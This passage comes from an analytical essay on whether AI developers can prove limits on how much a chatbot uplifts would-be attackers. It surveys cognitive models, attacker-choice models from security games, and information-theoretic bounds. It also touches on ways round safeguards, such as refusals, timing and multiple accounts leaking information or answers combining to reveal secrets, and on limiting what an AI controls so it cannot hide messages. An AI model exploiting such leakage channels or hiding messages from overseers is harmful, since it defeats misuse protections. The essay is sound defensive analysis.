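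Critics doubted that Centaur was reading the tasks. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, removed the instructions from four tasks or replaced them with an order to always choose J. Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models did, although less well than with the original instructions. Oh and Gobet later tested smaller models trained in the same way. Hiding what people saw and the results of their choices removed about three-quarters of what the models had learned, so these models were using the content of the task. But on new experiments, only three of the fourteen models beat the best model without the extra training, and Oh and Gobet regard such models as unvalidated outside the kinds of experiment they were trained on.

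For a verifier, the more damaging criticism concerns predictions made without watching the person. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes predicting someone's next choice from generating a whole sequence of choices. In one of its tasks, the better of two options becomes the worse one halfway through. A model that always repeats the last choice predicts most of a person's choices correctly, because people mostly repeat themselves. But when that model generates the whole sequence, it never switches options. Centaur switched less than people do, and in some runs not at all.

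Binz and colleagues ran Centaur on its own in three other tasks, and its scores and exploration in one of them were close to people's. Namazova and colleagues tested Centaur on the same task and found that its choices didn't change as people's do when more turns remain. Both results can be true, because two players can reach similar totals in different ways. A chatbot's developer would need the harder kind of prediction, where the model runs on its own, because nobody reports the attacker's choices back to it.

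Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at Bristol, and colleagues argue in *Centaur: A model without a theory* that Centaur also lacks the most basic limits of human cognition, so it behaves in wildly implausible ways after simple changes to an experiment. An upper bound on what a person can do has to come from those limits.

### Simulated novices know too much

A developer could also ask a language model to play the attacker, which would be much cheaper than recruiting 153 people. Education researchers already use language models to play students when they train and test AI tutors.

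The simulated students tend to perform too well. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026) compared them with real children, who got 69 percent of the questions right on average, and found that the simulated children's scores were nearly perfect. Random guessing matched the real spread of scores better than any leading model did, and more capable models were worse at imitating the children. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a language model can't truly "unknow" something.

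*Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (Xu and Beigman Klebanov, 2026) found the same leakage of knowledge in 130 conversations between teachers and simulated learners. In recreations of the situations where it had occurred, more capable models generally leaked less often. One study measured test scores and the other measured repeated lapses, so it is unclear whether progress in AI will solve the problem.

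The leaked knowledge would hide uplift, because a simulated novice who already knows what the chatbot explains gains nothing from the explanation.

Training on real people's records may help. *StudentSim* (2026) trains each simulator on one learner's behaviour and tests it on answers that the same learner gave elsewhere. The paper leaves open how closely the simulator matches what the learner would do after receiving guidance, and suggests testing this in controlled studies with real students. For an attacker, the response to guidance is the uplift, so checking the simulator would require the human trials it was meant to replace.

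### Doing a task with help and learning to do it

Most of these models estimate what a person has learned, but someone can complete a task with AI and learn little from it. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports an experiment in which 52 programmers did two tasks with an unfamiliar software library, and a randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The group that had used the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, and the gap was widest on questions about finding errors. That group wasn't significantly faster on average, but all 26 finished the second task, compared with 22 of the 26 without AI.

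The averages combine people who used the assistant in very different ways. The four who had it write all the code finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes, and scored 39 percent on the quiz. The seven who asked it only conceptual questions took 22 minutes and scored 65 percent. These groups are tiny and the participants chose their own approach, so the approach may not have caused the difference.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer split between performance and learning. In its second experiment, people solved fraction problems with or without GPT-5, then did three more without it. The AI group did better while it had help, but solved only 71 percent of the later problems, compared with 77 percent for the other group. The drop was concentrated among people who said they had mainly asked for answers. The paper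 also cites an earlier trial in which GPT-4 harmed high-school students' later unaided work in mathematics, although a version designed to tutor them did less harm.

For misuse, how well someone performs with help usually matters more than what the person has learned. An attacker has to succeed only once and can use the chatbot throughout. Knowledge tracing could correctly rate someone who delegates everything as having mastered nothing, yet that person could still finish the job. Learning matters when the AI can't do the work, as with manual skill, or when its advice is wrong and the user has to notice. It also matters if the attacker loses access. People who rely on AI may then perform worse than if they had never used it, but a developer can't base a guarantee on this because the attacker may switch to another model.

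### From the average learner to the ablest attacker

If everyone learned at nearly the same speed, a limit for the most capable member of an adversary class would be close to a limit for the average one. A 2023 study led by Kenneth Koedinger, which covered 27 datasets from nearly 7,000 students, seemed to show that people do learn at nearly the same speed. Students differed a lot in what they knew at the start, but very little in how fast they improved. A student at the 25th percentile for learning speed needed about eight attempts to reach 80 percent accuracy on a typical skill, and one at the 75th percentile needed about seven.

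Lee and colleagues repeated the analysis on 26 of those sets and reproduced the result. Then they used only each student's first ten attempts at each skill, which was possible for 20 sets. The estimated spread in learning speed rose by a median of 118 percent, while the spread in starting knowledge hardly changed. One likely reason is that the model fits a straight line to each student's progress, which is usually steep at first and flat later. The slope therefore depends on how long a student keeps practising, and many tutoring programs stop students once they do well.

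The choice of data matters most at the extremes. The model adds a fixed amount to a student's log-odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)), with each attempt. Combining the median figures from Lee and colleagues gives a rough estimate of how many attempts it takes to go from a 5 percent to a 50 percent chance of success:

| Data used | Average learner | Learner three standard deviations faster |
|---|---|---|
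| All attempts | 33 | 18 |
| First ten attempts only | 23 | 10 |

Nobody knows which row is closer to the truth. If learning speeds followed a bell curve, as the model assumes, about one learner in 740 would be this fast. But 21 of the 26 sets have fewer than 130 students, so those sets contain little evidence about such fast learners. Studies of movement have the same weakness. *Evaluating Individual Differences in Implicit Perceptual-Motor Learning* found no stable differences in how fast people picked up sequences of movements without trying to, but acknowledges that its samples may have missed rare talent.

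None of these records come from attackers. Data on schoolchildren doing assigned mathematics doesn't show how fast a determined adult learns, and collecting more of it wouldn't change that.

A proof also needs extremely low learning rates. Suppose mastery means being able to do a skill with the chatbot's help, and someone starts with no chance of having mastered it. To keep the chance of mastery within 5 percent after ten practice opportunities, the learning rate can be at most about 0.5 percent per opportunity. For a hundred opportunities, the limit is 0.05 percent. If a better chatbot raised the rate from 0.5 to 2 percent, the chance of mastery after ten opportunities would rise from 5 to 18 percent. Data from students who used the old chatbot can't rule out such an increase.

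### Where a learning model could work

Prediction is more promising for one narrow skill with a clear test of success. Suppose a university's teaching laboratory has records of 3,000 beginners learning a manual technique, and the fastest needed 40 attempts. By the rule of three, the university can be 95 percent confident that no more than about 0.1 percent of similar students would need fewer than 40. This estimate doesn't require choosing between a power curve and an exponential, or assuming a bell curve. Collecting this much data is realistic for some skills, since a later study of learning speed used records from more than 15,000 students of one mathematics program.

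Suppose that nobody outside the course can get more than five attempts at the technique. To master it, an attacker would have to learn more than eight times as fast as the fastest of the 3,000 students. That margin allows for unusual talent, stronger motivation and a better AI tutor, and the university can check each term whether any student has beaten the record.

The calculation is also easy to verify. In Bayesian knowledge tracing without observed answers, raising the starting probability or the learning rate never lowers the predicted mastery. The university can therefore give a range for each, and the verifier only has to check the case where both are at their highest.

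But the argument depends on the cap of five attempts at least as much as on the psychology. A university can enforce the cap with a locked door and a booking system, whereas the developer of a public chatbot can't stop anyone from practising elsewhere.

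## Can an attacker's choices be given probabilities?

Our attacker's 1.4 percent overall chance of success depends on weights we invented: 70 percent for giving up, 20 percent for carrying on alone and 10 percent for taking the answer to a skilled friend. If we assumed instead that the attacker never gave up and had a 40 percent chance of going to a friend, the overall chance would be 5 percent. Models of learning predict what a person could do, so they can't supply the probability that the person will choose each option.

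### The government's event tree

The US Department of Homeland Security once tried to assign probabilities to real attackers' choices. It completed its first bioterrorism risk assessment in January 2006, under a presidential directive that required a new one every two years. The assessment used an event tree, a diagram that branches at each uncertain step. Each branch has a probability, and multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of that sequence of events. Engineers use event trees for nuclear reactors, where a typical step is whether a pump works or fails. In the department's tree, some steps were attackers' decisions, and those had fixed probabilities too.

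The department asked for an outside review. The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) found mathematical and statistical mistakes that had corrupted the results, needlessly complicated probability models, and far more detail than the data could support. A tree with only ten yes-or-no steps has 1,024 paths, and if each probability depends on everything that came before, someone has to estimate 1,023 probabilities. The reviewers also objected that the department hadn't treated terrorists as intelligent adversaries.

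A fixed probability can't account for how an intelligent adversary responds to defences. Suppose an attacker can take route A, with a 10 percent chance of success, or route B, with a 4 percent chance, and the tree gives each route a probability of 50 percent. The overall chance of success is 7 percent. A new safeguard then cuts the chance on route A to 1 percent. If the tree still gives each route 50 percent, the overall chance falls to 2.5 percent, which would support a limit of 3 percent. But an attacker who notices the safeguard will take route B and have a 4 percent chance. Someone attacking through a chatbot would notice quickly, because a refusal shows them which kind of question to avoid.

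The Department of Homeland Security promised in its *Comments Relative to the National Research Council Report* to take up the credible and substantiated recommendations. The reviewers had also collected alternative ways of assessing what terrorists might do from outside experts.

### Solving the attacker's problem

Adversarial risk analysis, which the statisticians Rios Insua, Rios and Banks introduced in 2009, calculates the attacker's choice instead of taking it as given. The analyst starts with probability distributions over the attacker's aims, resources and beliefs. As Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020) explain in *Adversarial risk analysis*, the analyst then solves the problem from the opponent's side. Each possible attacker has a best option, and the share of possible attackers who would pick an option becomes its probability:

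P(attacker chooses a, given defence d) = P(a is the attacker's best option under d)

Suppose the attacker values success by route B at k times success by route A, perhaps because route B carries less risk of arrest. Before the safeguard, they take route B if 4k is more than 10, that is, if k is more than 2.5. If the analyst thinks k is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 5, each route gets 50 percent, as in the tree. After the safeguard, k only has to be more than 0.25, so the probability of route B rises to 95 percent. The overall chance of success is 0.95 × 4 + 0.05 × 1, or 3.85 percent, so the analyst correctly refuses to support the 3 percent limit.

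These probabilities change with the defence, but they still depend on the analyst's beliefs about k. With k between 0 and 2, route B would have had a probability of zero before the safeguard. The analyst also has to decide how the attacker reasons. *Robustness for Adversarial Risk Analysis* describes the usual assumption, that the attacker maximises expected utility, while Banks and colleagues also let the analyst express uncertainty about the style of reasoning. That describes the analyst's knowledge more honestly, but it adds another distribution that nobody can check against real attackers. A verifier could instead assume that the attacker takes whichever route is more likely to succeed. This gives 4 percent, barely higher than 3.85, and requires no beliefs about k.

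### Guards, gates and noisy choices

Researchers can observe choices directly in a security game, a model in which a defender has too few guards to cover every target and places them at random. The attacker learns how often each target has a guard, then picks one to attack. *The Human Element* (Pita, 2012) reports that police at Los Angeles International Airport have used software based on such games since 2007 to randomise checkpoints and dog patrols. The early systems assumed that attackers always choose the target with the highest expected value.

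In *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games* (2013), Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues tested this assumption with paid online workers. Their version of the airport had eight gates and three guards. In one game, gate 1 had a guard 59 percent of the time. A player who chose it won 8 points if it was unguarded and lost 3 if it was guarded, so the expected score was 0.41 × 8 − 0.59 × 3, or about 1.5 points.

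People often choose a gate that isn't the best one. The quantal response model assumes that they make such mistakes at random, and that they make cheap mistakes more often than expensive ones:

P(option i) = exp(L × vᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(L × vⱼ)

Here vᵢ is the value of option i to the attacker, and L measures how reliably the attacker picks the better option. For two options worth 5 and 3:

| L | Option worth 5 | Option worth 3 |
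|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 percent | 50 percent |
| 0.5 | 73 percent | 27 percent |
| 2 | 98 percent | 2 percent |

Yang and colleagues used the quantal response model to place the guards, and at least 80 people played each game. On average, the defender did significantly better in all seven sets of payoffs than with pure worst-case play, which assumes that the attacker will pick whichever target hurts the defender most. The defender also did significantly better in six of the seven than with the strategy that assumes a perfectly rational attacker.

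The model was much worse at predicting individuals. In new games, about two-thirds of players chose a gate other than the one it rated most likely. People also made choices that looked almost pointless. About 10 percent of players chose a gate with a reward of 1 point and a penalty of 10. Two of the rival methods left that gate nearly unguarded because they predicted that hardly anyone would choose it, and the defender lost 6 points each time an attack there succeeded. Worst-case play did poorly on average, but its worst result was generally better than those of the other methods.

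### MATCH

An algorithm called MATCH, which Pita, John and colleagues presented in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games* (2012), gives up on precise prediction. It plans for a rational attacker but limits how much the defender can lose if the attacker does something else. For every other target j, the guards' positions have to satisfy

defender's planned result − defender's result at j ≤ β × (attacker's best value − attacker's value at j)

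If the attacker's best target is worth 5 points to them and another is worth 3, they lose 2 points by choosing the second. With β = 1, that choice can lower the defender's payoff by at most 2 points. Pita proved in his thesis that β = 0 gives worst-case play and that a very large β gives the solution for a perfectly rational attacker. The defender can set β anywhere in between, depending on how much average performance they will give up for protection against unexpected choices.

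Pita and colleagues ran 8,823 games with 363 people, keeping β at 1 throughout. In 100 new sets of payoffs, MATCH did significantly better than quantal response in 42 and significantly worse in 6, with no clear difference in the other 52. In 83 of the 100 sets, players' choices differed from the quantal response predictions by more than chance would explain.

The value of L might have been wrong, so it was re-estimated for 15 of the games that MATCH had won. The new values ran from 0.01 to 1.39. With two options worth 5 and 3, the chance of choosing the worse one is 49.5 percent at the lowest value and 6 percent at the highest. The refitted strategies were then tested on new players. MATCH still won 8 of the 15 games and lost none, and the refitted predictions failed in all 15.

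These results suggested that modeling people's choices might not be worth the trouble. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), who include two of the people behind MATCH, showed in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games* that the trouble was largely with the particular model. They kept the noisy choice but replaced expected value with a weighted sum:

value = −9.85 × chance of a guard + 0.37 × reward + 0.15 × penalty

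The penalty is a negative number, so it also lowers the value. With these weights, raising the chance of a guard by 10 percentage points puts people off about as much as removing 2.7 points of reward. Nguyen and colleagues learned the weights from only 33 people playing ten games, and the share of games in which the predictions passed the test of fit rose from 8 to 51 percent. The new model also beat MATCH:

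| Comparison | Learned model better | No significant difference | MATCH better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original quantal response, 100 games | 6 | 52 | 42 |
| New model, 22 games, online workers | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| New model, 22 games, intelligence experts | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| New model, 22 games with 24 targets | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| The same 24-target games, weights relearned | 11 | 10 | 1 |

The experts, 27 current or former members of an Israeli intelligence unit, were only slightly more rational than the online workers, with an L of 0.91 instead of 0.77. Given options worth 5 and 3, the experts would choose the better one 86 percent of the time and the workers 82 percent. The learned model lost some of its lead when the players or the number of targets changed, but regained it in the larger games after the researchers relearned the weights from 388 choices. MATCH also improved once it had the new description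 of people and a tuned β. The learned model then beat it in only 5 games and lost in 3, with the other 14 undecided.

MATCH probably beats pure worst-case play on average, though the evidence is indirect. Quantal response beat worst-case play on average, and MATCH mostly did at least as well as quantal response.

Learned models therefore help a defender who has good data and cares about the average result, but a verifier needs more. Even the winning model's predictions failed in about half the games, although the games had eight clearly labelled options and known payoffs. MATCH is more like a guarantee because its limits on the defender's losses hold whichever target the attacker picks, but those limits are loose for targets that the attacker supposedly doesn't want. If, according to the model, a target is worth 10 points less to the attacker than the best one, then with β = 1 the defender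 can lose 10 points there, and an attacker with unexpected preferences may choose it.

### When the two sides want opposite things

Choice models are most useful when the attacker's gains differ from the defender's losses. Pita's thesis shows that when the two are equal, planning for a perfectly rational attacker gives the same result as planning for the worst case. Any mistake by the attacker can then only help the defender.

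The 5 percent limit is almost a contest of this kind, since the attacker wants a dangerous capability that the public wants to keep from them. A verifier can therefore assume that the attacker chooses well, without predicting what they will do. If they choose badly, their chance of success is lower than the model's estimate. This is sound, but the student doesn't get the answer, because the assumption ignores everyone who would have given up.

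Predicting attackers' choices would matter more for a limit on total harm. Many criminals would presumably rather commit a profitable fraud than cause an epidemic, so a model that assumes they would all try to cause an epidemic greatly overstates the expected damage. To lower the estimate because of that preference, however, the developer needs to know how many people don't share it.

### Asking experts instead

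If nobody has observed an attacker's choices, a developer can ask experts to estimate the risk. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3 percent. The estimate rose to 1.5 percent when the experts assumed that language models had reached certain capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

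A fivefold increase is useful information for a government deciding whether to act. But these figures combine how many people try, what they choose to attempt and whether they succeed, so a verifier can't extract the probability of any one decision from them. They are also nearly impossible to check. At 0.3 percent a year, the chance of a decade with no such epidemic is 97 percent, and at 1.5 percent it is 86 percent. Ruling out the higher figure at the usual 5 percent significance level would take about 200 years without such an epidemic.

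The institute's later survey at least tested forecasters on something measurable, by asking them to predict the result of the eight-week laboratory trial. Parry and colleagues report that after participants saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts, their estimates of outbreak risk converged into a notably narrower range. Some of that convergence presumably came from learning from the trial. But the participants had also read each other's answers, so their estimates were no longer independent, and their agreement is weak evidence that the estimate is right. A developer who treated the narrower range as a bound would be relying on consensus about an event that none of the forecasters has observed.

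### Frequent attacks and rare ones

Poaching suits choice models much better. Poachers return to the same parks, and the snares they leave show where they went. In April 2014, rangers in Uganda's Queen Elizabeth National Park tested a system that represents poachers as a mixture of imperfectly rational attackers. The US Coast Guard has used MATCH to randomise patrols since spring 2012, and has also used a system for protecting fisheries that combines a model of attackers' behaviour with robust limits. The poaching data is still incomplete, because patrols mostly find snares where they search. But if rangers follow the model to the wrong area, they find out within a season and can correct the model.

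People try to get around chatbots' safeguards every day, and developers can record which approaches they try and what they switch to after a refusal. In the airport game, a few hundred choices were enough to improve the guards' strategy. Predictions from similar records could help a developer decide which suspicious conversations a small team of reviewers should read first. If the predictions are wrong, the reviewers waste time and get to some attacks later, but no proof depends on the predictions.

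Probabilities are harder to justify for someone trying to cause mass casualties. Known biological weapons programmes are too few to learn from, and even a million attempts by teenagers to make a chatbot swear are very little help in predicting what such a person would do. The developer also can't rely on correcting the model after a few failures, because one failure may be the catastrophe. For the decision about the stalled laboratory procedure, the world model should therefore list the attacker's options, including help from the skilled friend, without assigning them probabilities.

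## What can be proved with no model of the person?

Even a list of the attacker's options describes the attacker, because somebody has to decide what to include. One kind of proof avoids this by counting the messages the chatbot could send. If there are only a few, the attacker could have guessed the right one, so the chatbot can't have helped very much.

Suppose the chatbot can send at most 2^k different messages, which means that its answer carries at most k bits. A person without the chatbot could pick one of these messages at random and act on it. Whatever the chatbot would have sent, the guess matches it with probability 1/2^k, and the person is then exactly as well off as someone with the real answer. So

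P(success without the answer) ≥ P(success with the answer) / 2^k

and therefore

P(success with the answer) ≤ 2^k × P(success without it)

The derivation doesn't mention skill, money, time or friends, which matter only through the person's unaided chance. If that chance is one in a million, the bound grows like this:

| Bits | Possible messages | Highest possible chance with the answer |
|---|---|---|
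| 1 | 2 | 2 in a million |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 15 | 32,768 | about 3 percent |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | above 1, so the bound is vacuous |

The parlour game of twenty questions works for the same reason: twenty yes-or-no answers can pick out one thing among a million.

Ordinary text carries far more than twenty bits. If each word of a 500-word answer were one of only 100 plausible choices, the chatbot could send 100^500 different answers, which is about 3,300 bits. Our attacker's unaided chance is 1 percent, so two bits give a bound of 4 percent and three give 8. The 5 percent limit therefore allows only two yes-or-no answers.

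### What the count has to include

Refusing a request can also reveal information. *Measuring Information Leakage using Gain Functions*, a set of slides by Chatzikokolakis, Alvim and colleagues (2013), gives the example of a login program that reveals a little about the right password by rejecting a wrong one. The time a cryptographic operation takes can also reveal something about the key.

A chatbot that can say yes, say no or refuse has three possible messages. If the user can also tell in which second of a minute the reply arrived, there are 180 possible messages, and the bound for the one-in-a-million attacker rises from 3 to 180 in a million. The developer can close this timing channel by sending every reply after the same delay. Showing users the model's reasoning opens a much wider channel. *Bits Leaked per Query* (Kaneko and Baldwin) found that such extra output sharply reduces the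 number of queries an attack needs.

The count also has to cover the whole conversation. Ten yes-or-no answers carry ten bits, and an attacker who opens a second account gets ten more.

If the chatbot chooses from a published list of eight possible causes, the list may help a person more than the choice does. The unaided person in the calculation must therefore also have the list, so the bound covers only what the choice adds.

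The hardest assumption to justify is that people would act on their own guess as they would on the chatbot's answer. An attacker who gives up unless the chatbot encourages them has almost no chance of succeeding unaided, but a single "yes" could raise that chance to 3 percent, far more than doubling it. The unaided chance in the formula is the chance that someone succeeds if they guess the chatbot's message and work on it as hard as if the chatbot had sent it. Neither the history of weapons programmes nor a trial with an internet-only group measures that chance.

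In a different trial, researchers would give each person in the control group a message drawn at random from the chatbot's list, without saying that it was random. If 300 people acted on a random yes or no and all failed, the rule of three would limit their chance of success to about 1 percent, and the chance with the real answer to about 2 percent. The participants would still have to resemble attackers, but the result would hold even for a cleverer chatbot, because it would have to choose from the same two messages.

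The bound also works for an uplift specification. Subtracting the unaided chance from both sides gives

uplift ≤ (2^k − 1) × P(success without the answer)

Overestimating the attacker's unaided chance is safe here because it makes the right-hand side larger, although in other cases it can lead to a false proof of low uplift. One bit adds at most 1 percentage point to our attacker's chance, which is within the earlier limit of 1.5, but two bits could add 3 points and exceed it.

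Both limits still require an upper estimate of the unaided chance. A developer could avoid needing this estimate only if the regulator limited the ratio of the aided chance to the unaided chance, for example by requiring that no answer more than double anyone's chance. A yes-or-no answer would satisfy that rule for everyone who meets the assumptions. But the ratio is a poorer guide to harm than the difference between the two chances.

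### One bit for the AI, many for the reader

Ammann has suggested having the verifier prove both that an answer is correct and that it is the only correct one. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, so it controls just one bit, however long the answer is. It can't hide a message in its choice of wording or slip in a plan of its own. Where uniqueness is too hard to prove, she would limit how much choice the AI has among acceptable solutions.

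Her proposal limits what the AI controls, but misuse depends on what the reader learns. Suppose an AI works out the four-digit code of a lock. Only one code opens the lock, so the AI has only one bit of control. But if the reader is a thief, their chance of opening the lock on the first try rises from 1 in 10,000 to certainty.

The guessing bound must count every message the reader couldn't rule out beforehand. For the lock, these are the 10,000 codes and the refusal. Likewise, a proof that the stalled laboratory procedure has only one fix would stop the AI from manipulating the user, but it wouldn't limit how much the fix helps an attacker.

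### The theorem behind the guess

Quantitative information flow, a branch of computer security, measures how much a program's visible outputs reveal about a secret. *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2012) extended the measure to represent many kinds of attacker. Its gain function g(w, x) gives the attacker's benefit from taking action w when the secret is x. That benefit can come from guessing the whole secret, part of it or something close to it.

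In the laboratory case, x could be the reason the procedure stalls, w whatever the reader does next, and g(w, x) the chance that this leads to success. Let p(x) be the reader's initial belief in x, and C(y | x) the probability that the system sends message y when the secret is x. Someone who always takes the best action has these chances of success:

without the message: max over w of Σₓ p(x) g(w, x)

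with the message: Σᵧ max over w of Σₓ p(x) C(y | x) g(w, x)

For each message y, replacing C(y | x) by its largest value over all x can only raise the second expression. That value no longer depends on x, so it can move outside the inner sum, which leaves

chance with the message ≤ [Σᵧ maxₓ C(y | x)] × chance without it

The factor in brackets is never more than the number of possible messages, so the theorem implies the guessing bound. The factor can be lower if the system is noisy. For a yes-or-no answer that is wrong a quarter of the time, it is 0.75 + 0.75, or 1.5 instead of 2.

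The result holds for every non-negative gain function g, so nobody has to write one down. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) calls this result the "miracle" theorem and cites an extension to attackers who want to know something related to the secret rather than the secret itself, such as what would work in their own laboratory.

The factor can't be lowered without assumptions about the attacker. *Compositional security and collateral leakage* (2016) notes that some combination of gain function and initial beliefs always reaches it. For example, if exactly one of eight equally likely changes would fix the procedure and the reader has time to try only one, telling them the right one raises their chance of success from one in eight to certainty.

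The theorem does assume that people choose the action with the best average result. *An Extension of the Adversarial Threat Model in Quantitative Information Flow* (2024) shows that leakage can exceed the usual limit when the adversary combines outcomes in some other way. An everyday example is someone so afraid of failure that they never act on a guess.

### A budget for dangerous knowledge

A developer who wants to keep sending ordinary text could try to limit only what it reveals about dangerous subjects. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, define such a limit, which they call information censorship. They start with a malicious question and the set A of answers that an attacker must not learn. The attacker believes each answer a with probability p(a) before the conversation and p(a | h) after a conversation h. The leakage is

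Σ over a in A of p(a | h) × log [p(a | h) / p(a)]

The logarithm measures how much the attacker's belief has grown, and the factor before it gives more weight to beliefs that end up strong. A rise from 10 to 90 percent and a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 percent are both ninefold, but with base-2 logarithms the first leaks 2.85 bits and the second about 0.03. Growing confidence in a harmless answer doesn't count as leakage.

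A system meets the definition if its expected leakage stays within a budget for every set of k questions and every attacker in a stated family of initial beliefs. If each answer alone leaks at most ε, Glukhov and colleagues prove that k answers leak at most

kε + a term for the dependence between answers

The extra term is needed because two answers that are harmless separately can reveal a secret together. Suppose one answer is a random digit, and the other is the last digit of the sum of that digit and a secret digit. Neither answer alone reveals the secret, but anyone with both can work it out by subtraction. The term disappears if the answers are independent once the truth is fixed, or if the truth fully determines them.

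Their example of a system that keeps to the budget gives the real answer with probability t and otherwise returns something empty, where

t = budget per answer / worst-case leakage of one answer

or 1 if the budget is larger than the leakage. Suppose the total budget is 0.5 bits over 50 questions, one answer can leak at most 2 bits, and the dependence term is zero. Each answer then has a budget of 0.01, so t is 0.005 and the chatbot answers one question in 200.

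The proof assumes that an empty reply reveals nothing. This is reasonable if the chatbot returns empty replies at random to everyone. If it returned them only for suspicious questions, the user could learn from them which questions were suspicious.

If empty replies are worthless, honest users keep only a fraction t of the chatbot's usefulness, or 0.5 percent in the example. A cleverer filter might do better, but a second theorem shows that under any filter that keeps to the budget, an honest user can learn at most ε plus two allowances about their own question. The first allowance covers whatever the user would still not know after learning what the attacker wants to know. The second covers what the chatbot's reply reveals about harmless conclusions. When the student and the attacker ask the same question and every useful answer is dangerous, both allowances are zero, so the student can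 learn at most 0.01 bits per answer, the same limit as the attacker.

The method also needs a description of what attackers believe. A reply leaks 2 bits to an attacker who gave the right answer a 25 percent chance and is now certain of it. It would leak 10 bits to an attacker who gave that answer a 1 in 1,024 chance, and the same budget would then allow only one reply in 1,000. If the family included attackers who gave the right answer almost no chance, the chatbot could hardly ever reply. The limit therefore depends on the most ignorant attackers, even though they may be the least able to use what they learn.

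Expected leakage can also be small even when there is a substantial chance of a large leak. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* makes this objection to mutual information, the standard average measure, when an adversary sees only one output or a few. The objection also applies to the censorship budget, which averages over the chatbot's random choices. If the chatbot gives a real answer to each question with probability 1 in 200, someone who asks 50 questions has a 22 percent chance (1 − 0.995^50) of getting at least one. If one real answer were enough to succeed, the person's chance of success would far exceed the 5 percent limit even though the system stayed within its half-bit budget.

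### Why bits are the wrong unit

Suppose every fact needed to fix the stalled procedure is already in published papers. A reasoner with unlimited time would already have worked out the fix from them, so the chatbot's explanation would give it no new information. A verifier that counted only what the chatbot adds to the public record would therefore find zero bits and conclude that the answer can't raise anyone's chance of success. But the answer could greatly help a person who would never have worked out the fix alone. A developer who argues that everything attackers need is already on the internet makes the same mistake.

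Counting every possible message, whether or not its content is public, avoids this mistake because guessing at random requires no reasoning. But a page of text carries thousands of bits, which makes the bound vacuous. Subtracting what the public record already implies tightens the bound, but assumes that people have worked out all of those implications.

AlphaZero learned to play board games better than any human from the rules alone, without any human games, which shows how much a program can gain by working things out. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, point out that, by the standard measures of information, it learned almost nothing, because the rules and the training method are simple to describe. They also note that language models learn better from English in its normal order than in reverse, although both orders contain the same information. A good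 explanation may likewise help a reader just by putting public facts in a sensible order.

Finzi and colleagues propose epiplexity, a measure of the structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. It doesn't depend on any particular task, so a verifier can't use it to determine whether that structure would help someone in a laboratory.

### Usable information

An older fix measures information relative to what the observer can compute. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) starts with the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages carry a lot of information about the opponent's plans by the standard measure, because someone with unlimited computation could decrypt them, but they are useless to an observer who can't.

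Let V be the set of rules an observer can use to turn what they see into predictions. The uncertainty that remains about Y after seeing X is

H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average of −log₂(probability given to the true Y) that any rule in V achieves

and the usable information in X is H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X), where H_V(Y) is the uncertainty without X. If V contains every possible rule, this equals the standard measure.

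Suppose the procedure could be stalling for any of four equally likely reasons, which makes 2 bits of uncertainty. The user's laboratory notes contain enough clues to identify the reason, but a novice can't interpret them. The chatbot reads the notes and explains them, after which the novice gives the true reason a probability of 90 percent, leaving 0.15 bits of uncertainty:

| Reader | Usable information in the notes | In the chatbot's explanation | Gain |
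|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited reasoner | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 |
| Novice | 0 | 1.85 bits | 1.85 bits |

The explanation helps the novice even though everything in it was already in the notes. Xu and colleagues say that computation creates usable information here, violating the rule that processing data can't add information. *Data Checklist* (2024) is more careful, saying that processing makes existing information more usable without creating any, so the rule still holds for information in the standard sense.

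To use this measure, the developer has to choose V, which is a model of the person because it specifies what the reader can work out alone and what they can follow once someone explains it.

A developer can't make V safe by assuming a brilliant reader. Xu and colleagues prove that adding rules to V never increases the uncertainty, with or without the extra input. Both uncertainties can fall, so the difference between them can go up or down. In the table, the most capable reader gains nothing from the explanation, so a verifier based on that reader would classify it as harmless even if it helps less capable readers. Overrating the attacker under an uplift limit causes the same error.

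Xu and colleagues also prove that researchers can estimate usable information from samples if V, the set of prediction rules available to the observer, isn't too complicated. This works for linear formulas, and they also apply the measure to neural networks, because a computer can search such sets for the rule that predicts best. But nobody can search the set of ways a person might understand a paragraph. The definition also requires that the observer can always ignore the input, but a novice who can't tell good advice from bad may not know when to ignore it.

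Misleading advice does show up in the version for single messages, and a verifier would need that version because it checks one answer at a time. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) explains that the value for one case can be negative if the observer would have predicted better without the input. If a plausible but wrong answer lowers the novice's belief in the true reason from 25 to 5 percent, it carries −2.3 bits.

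Even a perfect choice of V would measure only how well someone predicts. The novice might identify the right reason but be too clumsy to act on it.

### Short answers and checked proofs

Counting messages is most useful when an answer of only a few bits is still valuable. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) propose a low-bandwidth Oracle, which can only answer yes or no or choose from a fixed list. They suggest that it could pick the research project most likely to succeed from a list covering many subjects. Choosing one of 32 projects takes only five bits but could direct years of work.

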